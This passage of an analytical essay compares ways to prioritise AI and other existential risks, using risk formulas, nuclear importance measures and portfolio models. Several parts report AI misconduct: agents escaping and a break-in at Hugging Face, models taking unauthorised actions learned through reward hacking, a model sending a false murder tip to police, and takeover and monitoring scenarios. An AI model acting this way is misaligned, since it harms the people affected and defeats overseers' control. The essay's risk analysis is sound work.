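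- **State action:** In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. That week Governor Gavin Newsom published an 85-page plan that would make companies disclose loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

It took no deaths to prompt these responses, but they were mostly promises, proposals and requests for information, and it is too early to know whether they have made a catastrophe less likely. The FTC's inquiry, the clearest example, can force companies to hand over documents, but it concerns possible harm to consumers and may not lead the agency to the technical reasons why agents escaped.

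The effects of a larger incident can still only be predicted. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the year's break-ins "early warning shots" and said major incidents could follow within a couple of years without more work on security, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*.

Harvard's Belfer Center wrote a pre-mortem of an AI-enabled terrorist attack that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has happened and work out why. Stephen Casper, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that something like this will eventually happen. He expects it to involve either a poorly safeguarded commercial model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. He sees credible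 risks within months or a year or two, if not already.

The thresholds are far below the tenth of humanity that Grey and Segerie use to define catastrophic harm, so the attack in the pre-mortem would be a lesser harm that might serve as a warning. Casper hopes the paper will help prevent the attack. If it happens anyway, he wants a better-informed discussion afterwards to prevent a second or third.

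That second aim matters because a frightened government may respond badly. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) predicts that a major attack could bring unpredictable, heavy-handed rules, including mandatory data collection and limits on distributing models. Its main concern is that such rules would help China overtake the United States. Rules written in a hurry could also easily target the method used in the last attack and miss more dangerous ones.

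Caution by companies might also weaken the pressure for laws. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that forecasters disagreed about the implications of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from general release. Some saw it as evidence that models had become dangerous enough for governments to restrict. Others expected voluntary restraint to replace government action.

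Reporting near misses is the best way to keep the benefit of warning shots without the deaths. AI companies have been slow to do this. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that OpenAI and others often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In November the US task force was still discussing national standards for reporting such incidents.

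### A test for lesser AI harms

Whether work on a lesser AI harm also protects against catastrophe depends on which catastrophe it is and how the two are connected. They may share a cause, the lesser harm may be a step toward the catastrophe, or the two may only resemble each other.

Preventing a small failure can help prevent a large one if it corrects a flaw that could cause both. Anthropic linked its models' unauthorised actions to training in which some models had learned that finding gaps in the rules would earn a reward, Infobae reports. A much more capable model with the same habit might find ways around human control, so better training could reduce both risks. Blocking a harmful action without correcting the habit behind it would leave the larger risk in place. When Claude sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, their spam filter caught it, Liu notes. That spared detectives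 some work but made the model no less likely to do something similar on another website.

A harm is on the path to a catastrophe if the catastrophe requires it to happen first or would be much less likely without it. For example, a system trying to evade control might have to escape from its developer's test environment. Stronger isolation would then help regardless of why the system wanted to escape. It would help much less if the developer had already released the same system with internet access, because the catastrophe could then happen without an escape from the test environment.

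A lesser harm merely resembles the catastrophe if the two share only a label. For example, sprained ankles and refinery explosions are both called safety failures, and biased hiring software and loss of control are both called AI failures. Fixing the hiring software is worthwhile for the applicants it treats unfairly, but that doesn't make it a way to prevent extinction.

To judge whether fixing a small failure would prevent a large one, we can assume the fix works perfectly and ask whether the catastrophe could still happen in the same way. The Texas City refinery could still have exploded even if BP had prevented every fall there. At Three Mile Island, the core would probably have survived if the operators had known how to recognise a stuck valve.

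Whether preventing small failures prevents a large one can depend on the catastrophe. Ending deepfake fraud would do almost nothing to stop a superintelligent system from seizing power. It might help prevent the social collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, but only if fraud damages public trust so much that people would stop cooperating in an emergency. Someone who wants to fund anti-fraud work for that reason needs evidence about trust and cooperation, because they can't tell from the number of frauds prevented whether the collapse has become less likely.

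## Counting knock-on effects in a risk's expected impact

A complete calculation of expected impact already includes cascades, because it sums over every outcome a risk could lead to. If a cyberattack on a power grid has a small chance of starting a chain of events that ends in human extinction, the sum includes extinction as one of the attack's possible outcomes. In principle, people who rank by expected impact and people who worry about cascades could use the same calculation.

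In practice, analysts usually stop tracing a risk's effects early in the chain. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), current methods often examine each route to harm separately, which makes it hard to model how routes combine and amplify one another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* identifies a similar problem with how second-order effects are handled, such as the political instability that could follow mass unemployment. But the same paper labels AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear attacks "first-order", and a large biological attack would surely have political consequences too. Much of the dispute is therefore about effects that analysts leave out of their estimates of expected impact.

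### What one event adds to the risk of another

Let X be an existential catastrophe and F an event or condition that might make it more likely. F's contribution to the probability of X is

P(F) × [P(X given F) − P(X given not F)]

The term in front of the bracket is the probability of F, and the bracket is how much F raises the probability of X. If a grid attack has a 30% probability and raises the chance of existential catastrophe from 3% to 5%, it contributes 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 percentage points.

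The formula follows from splitting the future into cases with F and cases without it:

P(X) = P(F) × P(X given F) + [1 − P(F)] × P(X given not F)

F's contribution is the total risk minus P(X given not F), the risk that would remain if F could never happen. In the example, the total risk is 3.6% and would fall to 3% if the attack were impossible, so the attack contributes 0.6 percentage points.

Ord measures a risk factor by the same quantity, asking how much lower the total risk would be without it. His guess of one in 60 for great-power war combines the probability of war with the danger it would bring. A one-in-three chance of a war that added five percentage points to the total risk would give one in 60, as would a one-in-six chance of a war that added ten. A funder would want to know which is closer to the truth, because diplomacy mainly makes war less likely, while limits on the worst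 weapons mainly make it less dangerous. The formula also works for what the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls a security factor, whose contribution is negative because it makes existential catastrophe less likely.

### Why the formula needs causes

A race between AI developers could make both minor accidents and catastrophe more likely. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord describes the danger that racing developers will cut corners on safety. The table gives invented probabilities for a case where the chance of a race is 50%.

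| | Chance of a minor accident | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 40% | 4% |
| No race | 10% | 1% |

Suppose the accidents themselves have no effect on the chance of catastrophe. An analyst who overlooked the race would still find a catastrophe in 3.4% of the futures with an accident and only 2.2% of those without one. Because accidents happen in a quarter of all futures, the formula would attribute 0.3 percentage points of risk to them, although they contribute none. Preventing every accident would leave the risk at 2.5%, while preventing the race would cut it to 1%.

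So "P(X given F)" has to mean the probability of X if someone made F happen without changing anything that came before it. Statisticians write this as P(X | do(F)). The same problem came up with the mining records, because roof falls can predict deaths without causing them.

A forum comment, *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, argues that existential risks and risk factors hardly differ, partly because probability theory treats them alike. If a grid attack makes catastrophe more likely, then someone who learns of a catastrophe should raise their estimate that a grid attack happened. This symmetry holds for inference but not for causation. Preventing the attack might prevent the catastrophe, but stopping the catastrophe at the last moment would not undo the attack.

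Changes in risk estimates can mislead in the same way. Ord thinks the existential risk from climate change has fallen since he wrote his book, for two reasons. Emissions are on course to be lower than the worst projections assumed, partly because people acted. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would likely warm the planet, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely. The lower emissions are evidence of what effort can achieve, but the new estimate means only that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

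Ord's question about war has this problem to some extent. In his book, he asked readers how much risk would disappear if they knew that the great powers would not fight this century. Anyone who knew that would also have learned that governments were probably getting on well, which could lower the risks from AI and pandemics for reasons other than the absence of war.

### When the smaller risk deserves the grant

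A funder who can supply the numbers can use the formula to choose between the control grant and the grid grant. Suppose a takeover by an AI system has a 2% probability and the control grant would cut it by a tenth, a gain of 0.2 percentage points. The grid attack has a 30% probability and, as before, would add 2 points to the chance of existential catastrophe if it happened. If a grid grant of the same size would cut the attack's probability by 40%, to 18%, the gain is 0.12 × 2, or 0.24 points.

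The grid grant wins, although takeover contributes more than three times as much to the total risk. But the result depends on the size of the added risk, which is 2 points here. The grants tie at about 1.67 points, where 0.12 times the added risk equals 0.2.

| Percentage points the attack adds to existential risk | Gain from the grid grant, in points | Better grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | Control |
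| 1 | 0.12 | Control |
| 1.67 | 0.20 | Tie |
| 2 | 0.24 | Grid |
| 5 | 0.60 | Grid |

Nobody has measured this number. The top row uses the knock-on effect from the first blackout example, and in that row the control grant is about 17 times as good.

Direct deaths barely matter here. If each attack killed 100,000 people, the grid grant would avert 12,000 expected direct deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would avert 800,000 expected deaths.

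A break-even figure is still useful because the funder only has to judge whether the true value is above or below it. At 1.67 points, about one attack in 60 would have to cause an existential catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. Ord's guess is that the entire threat of great-power war adds about that much to this century's risk. A single grid attack seems unlikely to add as much, since Italy had its power back within a day of its 2003 blackout. An increase that large is more plausible for an attack that could itself start a great-power war.

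### Layers of defence

Instead of asking what an event adds to the total, an analyst can follow one risk from its origin to the end. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide the path to extinction into steps, each with a defence that could stop it. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

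p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction.

If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, then p is 0.1%. Halving c, g or e halves p. But a cut of one percentage point lowers p more when it comes off a smaller probability. Cutting c by one point lowers p by a tenth, while the same cut to e lowers it by a fifth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which probability they can halve the most times with the money available.

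Some layers aren't worth funding for some risks. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, g is close to 100% and people can do little to lower it, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies. The last layer may also do little against an AI agent that is trying to kill everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that such an agent could anticipate people's plans for survival and defeat them. If so, e is near 100% for a takeover, and most of the money should go to the earlier layers. They recommend spending on all three layers for risks that each layer has a decent chance of stopping, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer run out, but only if the total budget is large.

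The model helps explain how a lesser harm can matter without directly causing a catastrophe. A regional war or a loss of public trust could weaken several defences at once. If such an event raised c, g and e by a tenth each, p would rise by about a third, since 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 is 1.33. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation, a collision between two planes on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra planes there, and the congestion forced aircraft to use the same route for taxiing and take-off.

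Multiplying the three numbers is always valid, but reducing one may change the others. Suppose a new safety rule halves the number of catastrophes by stopping only the ones that would have stayed local anyway. Then c halves, g doubles, and p stays the same, so the product does not change. Texas City was a similar case, since BP's work on falls and vehicle accidents did not change the chance of an explosion. The model also leaves out conflicts between layers. Travel restrictions, for example, could slow the spread of a disease but also delay research on a treatment.

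Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider it an open question whether the next dollar does more good against specific risks, clusters of risks or the underlying factors. They also say it is unclear how likely a civilisation would be to recover from collapse. More money should go to resilience if recovery is unlikely, but the dangers that could kill everyone directly should take priority if recovery is very likely.

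### How nuclear engineers rank components

A nuclear plant has thousands of components whose failure could contribute to a meltdown, and engineers have several ways of ranking them. Haugen and Rausand define the main ones in *Importance of Basic Events*. Birnbaum's measure, which the mathematician Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the probability of disaster if a component fails minus the probability if it doesn't. This is the bracketed term in the contribution formula. Multiplying it by the component's chance of failure gives the component's improvement potential, which is the same as its contribution.

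In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined two more measures of a component's importance for the US nuclear regulator. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which total risk would rise if the component were certain to fail. It helps engineers decide what they must keep reliable. Risk reduction worth is the factor by which total risk would fall if the component never failed, and it helps them choose what to improve.

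The table applies all four to the funder's example, on the assumptions that every takeover is an existential catastrophe and that the total risk is 3.6%.

| Measure | Takeover | Grid attack |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum's measure | 98 points | 2 points |
| Improvement potential | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Risk achievement worth | 28 | 1.4 |
| Risk reduction worth | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Takeover ranks first on every measure, but the grid grant does more good. None of the measures accounts for how much a given sum of money would reduce each probability, so that has to be estimated separately.

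These measures also have biases. Birnbaum's measure ignores how likely the event is. Risk achievement worth can never exceed one divided by the event's probability, as Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018) explain in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications*. A grid attack with a 30% probability therefore can't score above 3.3, however dangerous it is, while a takeover with a 2% probability could score up to 50. Someone who ranked AI risks this way would favour rare disasters over common harms before looking at any evidence about cascades.

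A high score can still be a useful warning that a system depends heavily on one safeguard. In an example from Vrbanić and colleagues, a plant's only safeguard fails 10% of the time. Engineers could cut the plant's risk to 5% either by halving that failure rate or by adding a backup that fails half the time. But halving the failure rate doubles the safeguard's risk achievement worth from 10 to 20, because everything still depends on it, whereas adding the backup leaves it at 10. An AI developer might likewise gain as much from adding a mediocre second monitoring system as from greatly improving the first. This assumes that the two systems fail independently, which is doubtful if both rely on similar language models.

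*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the regulator, lists other limits. Engineers usually score components one at a time, but a group can matter even when no single member does. Kasirzadeh's objection to listing AI harms separately is similar. An incomplete risk model also distorts every score, and the cut-off for calling a component important varies between applications. Where possible, the committee prefers to calculate how each decision would change the total risk. A funder would likewise compare the 0.2 and the 0.24 directly instead of ranking the risks first.

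Haugen and Rausand also suggest that analysts start with rough estimates, use Birnbaum's measure to find the events that affect the result most, and spend their time getting better data on those. In the funder's example, that would mean studying the 2 points before refining the estimate of the blackout's direct deaths.

### Interacting tipping points in the climate

Climate economists have calculated how knock-on effects change the value of prevention. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek's *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (2016) added five tipping points to a standard model of the climate and the economy. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system shifts into a different state. The five were a reorganisation of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, loss of the Greenland ice sheet, loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet,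 dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a more persistent El Niño.

In the model, the chance of passing each tipping point in a given year grows with warming above 1°C. It also depends on what has already tipped. The rate for each one is

b × (1 + f₁ + f₂ + …)

where b is its basic rate and there is an f for every other tipping point already passed. A positive f makes the next shift more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Cai and colleagues took these values from an earlier survey of climate scientists.

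They then calculated the social cost of carbon, meaning the future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, discounted to the year of emission. It rose from $15 to $116, but most of the increase has causes other than cascades.

| Version of the model | Social cost of carbon, per tonne |
|---|---|
| No tipping points | $15 |
| New assumptions about attitudes to risk and to spending over time | $36 |
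| Five tipping points added, with no effect on one another | $109 |
| Interactions between tipping points added | $116 |

The change in attitudes multiplied the cost by 2.4, and the tipping points multiplied it by a further 3.2. The interactions alone added only about 6%, partly because some are negative and partly because Cai and colleagues set their strength cautiously. With a more pessimistic reading of the survey, the final figure was $121.

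This average hides large effects in particular futures. If Greenland's ice sheet tips first, the social cost of carbon jumps because the Atlantic circulation, whose tipping would do the most damage, becomes more likely to tip. If the Atlantic circulation tips first, the social cost of carbon falls because nobody can prevent that damage any more, and Greenland becomes less likely to tip. So interactions may matter a great deal when deciding what to protect after the first failure, even if they matter little when planning in advance.

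The dollar figures are uncertain. Cai and colleagues assumed that each tipping point would eventually cost between 5% and 15% of world GDP, and they call these damage estimates the most debatable part of the model. Other plausible assumptions about damage and speed gave results from $50 to $166. The climate results also don't show how strongly AI failures interact. To build a similar model for AI, researchers would first have to ask experts how much each kind of failure changes the odds of the others, and those experts would have far less physical evidence than climate experts do.

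### Counting the same catastrophe twice

The contributions of individual risks can add up to more than the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a grid attack and a collapse of public trust. Each has an independent 50% chance of happening, and if both happen, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 2.5%. Preventing either one would remove all of that risk, so each contributes 2.5 percentage points, and the two contributions add up to 5. Each figure correctly measures how much the risk would fall if that factor disappeared, but adding them counts the same risk twice.

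Another mistake is to add conditional probabilities without weighting them. The comment *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* does this by writing the total probability of an event as its probability given one cause, plus its probability given the next, and so on. Four causes that each gave the event a 30% chance would then make it 120% likely. A correct sum multiplies each term by the probability of its cause and uses cases that don't overlap.

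Adding up outcomes is safer, since each future either ends in existential catastrophe or doesn't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the probability of an existential outcome into a part where a specified AI catastrophe happens along the way and a part where it doesn't, as in gradual, permanent disempowerment. These parts can't overlap, so an analyst can add their probabilities. The layered model covers only the part with a catastrophe. But the division isn't evidence about what caused the outcome, because a catastrophe could come before extinction without contributing to it.

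The funder's example may have the same overlap as the first blackout example. If the grid attack is dangerous because it would make a takeover easier, the two threats together account for 2 points of risk rather than 2.6, and funding both grants would reduce the risk by slightly less than 0.44 points. The comparison between the grants still holds, because each grant's gain is a reduction in the same total risk.

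### Knock-on effects that reduce risk

The bracket in the formula can also be negative for a harmful event, if the event serves as a warning shot. An estimate that counts only the harmful consequences will then be too high. Suppose a grid attack raises the chance of existential catastrophe from 3% to 5% three times out of four, but otherwise leads to reforms that lower it to 1%. The average after an attack is 4%, so the attack adds 1 point instead of 2. The grid grant then gains only 0.12 points, less than the control grant.

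The COVID-19 pandemic shows how hard it is to predict even the direction of such effects. Ord writes that people in biosecurity expected a burst of spending after it, followed by neglect. The burst never came, and he calls spending on defence against future pandemics disappointingly weak in the UK and even worse in the US. People united against the virus for a few months, then split along existing political lines. But researchers produced several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected the work to take at least a couple of years. An analyst in 2019 would have had to quantify all of this, including the possibility that a warning would prompt very little action.

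### Models of the path to an AI catastrophe

Since 2025, several groups have tried to model the steps that lead to knock-on effects instead of making a single guess about them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* contains flowcharts for six risks, from cyberattacks to gradual loss of control. The flowcharts can show where someone might intervene, but they don't include probabilities.

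*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes ways to include knock-on effects in a risk's expected impact. An event tree starts from one event and branches forward according to which safeguards work. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A Bayesian network links many variables and records how the probability of each depends on others, so analysts can update the whole model when they learn something about one part. These networks suit risks that share a cause, such as the race between developers.

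Fault trees can also help set priorities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends looking for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the disaster. If takeover alone is enough, it forms a set of one. A grid attack might cause the disaster only if backups also failed and government broke down, so preventing any one of the three would block that route. The paper also recommends looking for bottlenecks, the steps where an intervention would most disrupt the chain.

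Feedback, such as Kasirzadeh's spiral of surveillance and resistance, is harder to represent because an ordinary Bayesian network can't contain a loop. Analysts have to add a separate copy of the variables for each year or month, which quickly makes the model large.

In *Dark Speculation* (2025), one team writes detailed stories of how an AI catastrophe could unfold, and analysts use them to estimate the likelihood and severity of such events. The estimates feed a compound Poisson process, a model in which disasters arrive at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss is the average number of disasters per year multiplied by the average loss per disaster. In the standard version, one disaster doesn't make the next more likely, so a whole cascade has to be written as a single story and counted as one disaster.

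None of these methods supplies the missing evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that experts often dispute the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters.

In a small event tree for the grid attack, the 2 points could come from a 40% chance that an attack causes lasting disorder in many countries, followed by a 5% chance that the disorder leads to an existential catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. Historians and engineers could learn something about the 40% from past blackouts and wars, but they have no past cases from which to estimate the 5%. If the second probability were 4%, the attack would add only 1.6 points and the control grant would be the better choice.

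## Choosing a set of efforts instead of working down a ranked list

A funder with money for only one grant can compare what the control grant and the grid grant would each achieve. A funder with money for several must also consider how their results would combine. The usual method is to score each proposal, rank the scores and fund from the top until the money runs out. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that this method fails to get the most risk reduction for the money when the benefits of different efforts are uncertain and correlated, as they often are.

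### Overlapping benefits

The problem is easiest to see when proposals overlap. Suppose three proposals cost the same and the funder can afford two. A would avert 10 units of harm, B 9 and C 7, but A and B would avert 8 of the same units.

| Pair | Sum of separate scores | Harm the pair averts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 19 | 11 |
| A and C | 17 | 17 |
| B and C | 16 | 16 |

A funder who works down the list picks A and B, the worst of the three pairs. For example, A and B might be monitoring systems that catch mostly the same misbehaving AI agents, while C helps hospitals keep working through a blackout.

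The funder could avoid this mistake by rescoring the proposals after each grant. Once A is funded, B would avert only 1 more unit and C would avert 7. But the funder could still miss efforts that are much more effective together. Suppose D detects AI agents that have escaped and E can shut them down. Each averts 2 units alone, but together they avert 20. A funder who chose one grant at a time would pick A and then C, and would miss the best pair, D and E.

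Two efforts can also fail for the same reason. Suppose safety methods X and Y each have a 50% chance of working, but both depend on AI models writing down their reasoning honestly, so they work or fail together. Method Z has a 40% chance and doesn't depend on that assumption. If one working method is enough to prevent a disaster, X and Z together have a 70% chance of preventing it, compared with 50% for X and Y, so Z is the better method to add to X even though it ranks below Y.

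Correlation between efforts matters when a second success adds less than the first, or when the funder especially wants to avoid every effort failing at once. Both conditions seem likely for existential risks, because once one effort has prevented an extinction, another that would have prevented the same one adds no value. If the benefits added up, correlation wouldn't change the expected total. Cox argues that the scoring systems used in homeland security, environmental protection and computer security generally ignore these correlations, and recommends choosing a portfolio instead.

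Keisler and Linkov (2011), in *Managing a portfolio of risks*, explain that a funder can rank proposals by benefit per dollar and work down the list if the proposals affect one another only by competing for money. The funder should consider risks together if a decision or event concerning one could change the best decision about another. The control and grid grants meet that condition if a blackout would make an AI takeover easier. Two projects that could share expensive equipment meet it too, since funding both costs less than the sum of their budgets.

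Keisler and Linkov also point out that highly variable results, which managers of ordinary research usually dislike, can be desirable in a portfolio of risk-reduction projects. A safety project, like insurance, helps only when a disaster would otherwise have happened, so a long run of years in which a safeguard prevented nothing is a poor reason to cut its funding.

Ten proposals can be combined into 1,024 possible sets, and twenty into more than a million, so a funder can't examine them all by hand. A ranked list can still help a funder decide which proposals deserve a closer look. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses its Hazard Ranking System in roughly this way. The system scores contaminated sites, but the agency doesn't fund clean-ups in order of score, because the scores contain too little information about how far the contamination extends and what response each site needs.

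### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of estimating expected impact. A risk matrix is a table that combines ratings for frequency and severity into a priority such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%.

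Risk matrices can also put hazards in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example from Cox and his co-authors about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The ten-pound spill would get a higher severity rating, and so a higher priority. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

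The worst errors happen when severe hazards tend to be rare. Suppose a simple matrix splits probability at 50% and severity, scored from 0 to 100, at 50. A hazard's priority is low if both ratings are in the lower half, medium if one is in the upper half, and high if both are. The table applies this matrix to three invented hazards.

| Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
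| 60% | 15 | 9 | Medium |
| 35% | 40 | 14 | Low |
| 10% | 65 | 6.5 | Medium |

The lowest-priority hazard has the largest expected harm. A funder who picked at random would do better here than one who followed the matrix, which is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for such hazards. AI risks may well have the same pattern, since fraud is common and extinction can happen at most once.

Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, warns about another problem, a top category with no upper limit. If the most severe rating is "more than 1,000 deaths", an accident that kills 1,001 people gets the same rating as human extinction, which would kill about 8 million times as many. An assessor who believes the worst outcomes account for most of the total can't express that view in such a matrix.

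Rozell recommends either a very simple numerical estimate or open expert judgement, because a matrix can make subjective ratings look objective. For AI, the numbers would often be guesses too, but two people who write down 1% and 0.01% can see that they disagree by a factor of 100. If they had used words, both might have chosen "unlikely".

### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

The cost of prevention can also connect otherwise unrelated risks. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several catastrophes shouldn't necessarily avert all of them, even if averting each one on its own would be worth the cost. Paying to avert the first catastrophe leaves people poorer, so the next payment hurts more.

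In the simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless people pay to avert them. Each would halve consumption, which is roughly what people can buy and use. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption both now and at the future date. Welfare at each date is −1/C, where C is consumption, so losses hurt more when people are already poor.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
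|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to avert exactly one of the two catastrophes, even though an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve both projects. People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to avert either one while the other remained, and doing so costs 35%. But once one has been averted, averting the second is worth only 33% of remaining consumption and still costs 35% of it.

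Martin and Pindyck's full model has catastrophes that arrive at random and can happen more than once. They summarise the rule for choosing among them as "benefits add, costs multiply". The best set is the one with the highest value of

(1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / [(1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × …]

where the sum and the product include only the catastrophes in the set. B measures the benefit of averting each catastrophe and K the cost, both in terms of welfare. With the welfare measure used above, B is w/(1 − w), where w is the largest share of consumption people would give up to avert the catastrophe. K is t/(1 − t), where t is the share that averting it costs.

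In one of their examples, people would give up half their consumption to avert the first of three catastrophes, and averting it would cost a third of their consumption. Averting the second or the third is worth 37.5% of consumption and costs 20%. So B is 1 and K is 0.5 for the first catastrophe, while B is 0.6 and K is 0.25 for each of the others.

| Set averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| First | 1.33 |
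| First and second | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

Someone who picked catastrophes to avert, one at a time, would start with the first, add the second and then stop, because adding the third lowers the score. The best plan leaves out the first catastrophe, even though it would be the right choice if people could avert only one.

Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to rough figures for seven real threats: a very deadly virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Averting any one of them alone passed the cost-benefit test, but with the welfare measure above, the rule left out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. When they assumed a stronger aversion to large losses, the rule added climate catastrophe and dropped bioterrorism and storms. They call their estimates speculative, so the results don't establish which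 threats governments should ignore, but they do show that people who agree about every probability and cost can choose different sets because some are more averse to very large losses than others.

The model also implies that many small, worthwhile programmes can together use up so much that a large one no longer makes sense. Suppose averting each of many small catastrophes is worth 1% of consumption and costs 0.5%. Under the stronger aversion to losses, a large catastrophe that costs 5% to avert is then worth averting only if people would give up at least 8.7% to avoid it. Without the small catastrophes, anything above 5% would be enough.

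These effects are unlikely to matter for today's AI safety grants. Martin and Pindyck say that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning works if projects are very small compared with the economy and there aren't too many of them. A $1 million grant is tiny on that scale, but a long worldwide halt to AI development might be expensive enough for the rule to matter.

Extinction doesn't fit the model well. Martin and Pindyck treat the death of a given share of the population as equivalent to losing five times that share of consumption. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would already count as losing everything, so the model can't show how much worse extinction would be.

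### Why larger risks get an extra advantage

The way existential risks combine favours work on the larger risk, because removing one risk helps only in futures where no other risk causes a catastrophe. In *The Precipice*, Ord works through the arithmetic for two independent risks of 90% and 10%. The chance of surviving both is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, so the total risk is 91%. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total only to 90%, while removing the larger lowers it to 10%.

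| Two independent risks | Total risk | After removing the smaller | After removing the larger | Advantage of the larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 91% | 90% | 10% | 81 times |
| 10% and 1% | 10.9% | 10% | 1% | 11 times |

The 90% risk is nine times as large as the 10% risk, but removing it lowers the total risk 81 times as much. In general, removing a risk p when the other risk is q lowers the total by p × (1 − q). The benefit of removing the larger risk, divided by the benefit of removing the smaller one, is therefore the ratio of their odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p). Here the odds are 9 and 1/9, so the ratio is 81.

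For small risks, odds and probabilities are almost the same, so most of the extra advantage disappears. A 10% risk is ten times as large as a 1% risk, and removing it does 11 times as much good. Ord puts the risk at one in ten for unaligned AI and one in 1,000 for climate change, so removing the AI risk would do 111 times as much good, instead of 100 times. So only people who think AI is very likely to cause an existential catastrophe can treat this arithmetic as a strong reason to concentrate on AI. For everyone else, the size of the risk and the cost of reducing it matter far more.

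The calculation also assumes that the two risks are independent. If a breakdown in international cooperation would raise both, preventing that breakdown would reduce both. An analyst who considered only removing one risk or the other would miss that option.

### How people divide money between existential risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested how well people handle this arithmetic. They analysed answers from 2,072 Americans, recruited online, who passed an attention check. In each problem, a participant divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks to minimise the chance that any of the disasters happened. Participants knew the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability.

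The next dollar should go to the risk with the lowest ratio s/a, where s is the current probability of surviving the risk and a is how much that probability rises per dollar. Spending on that risk raises s, and so raises the ratio, until it equals another risk's ratio and the next dollar would be equally well spent on either.

A small increase in the chance of surviving one risk can help more than a large increase in the chance of surviving another. Suppose people have a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall survival chance of 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%. The first change helps more because it more than doubles the lower probability, while the second only doubles the higher one.

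Participants spread their money more evenly than was optimal. They sensibly gave more to risks that money could reduce easily, but too little to the risks that people were least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the answers and found that participants gave the survival probability only about a quarter of the optimal weight.

A second experiment described the same problems in terms of survival, and also told one group by how much the full budget would multiply each survival probability. Neither change helped. In the group that saw the multipliers, 59% failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others. Elga and colleagues therefore suggest that advisers present several complete budgets, each labelled with the total risk that would remain, instead of asking decision-makers to compare projects one by one. Advisers could also account for overlapping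 benefits when calculating each total.

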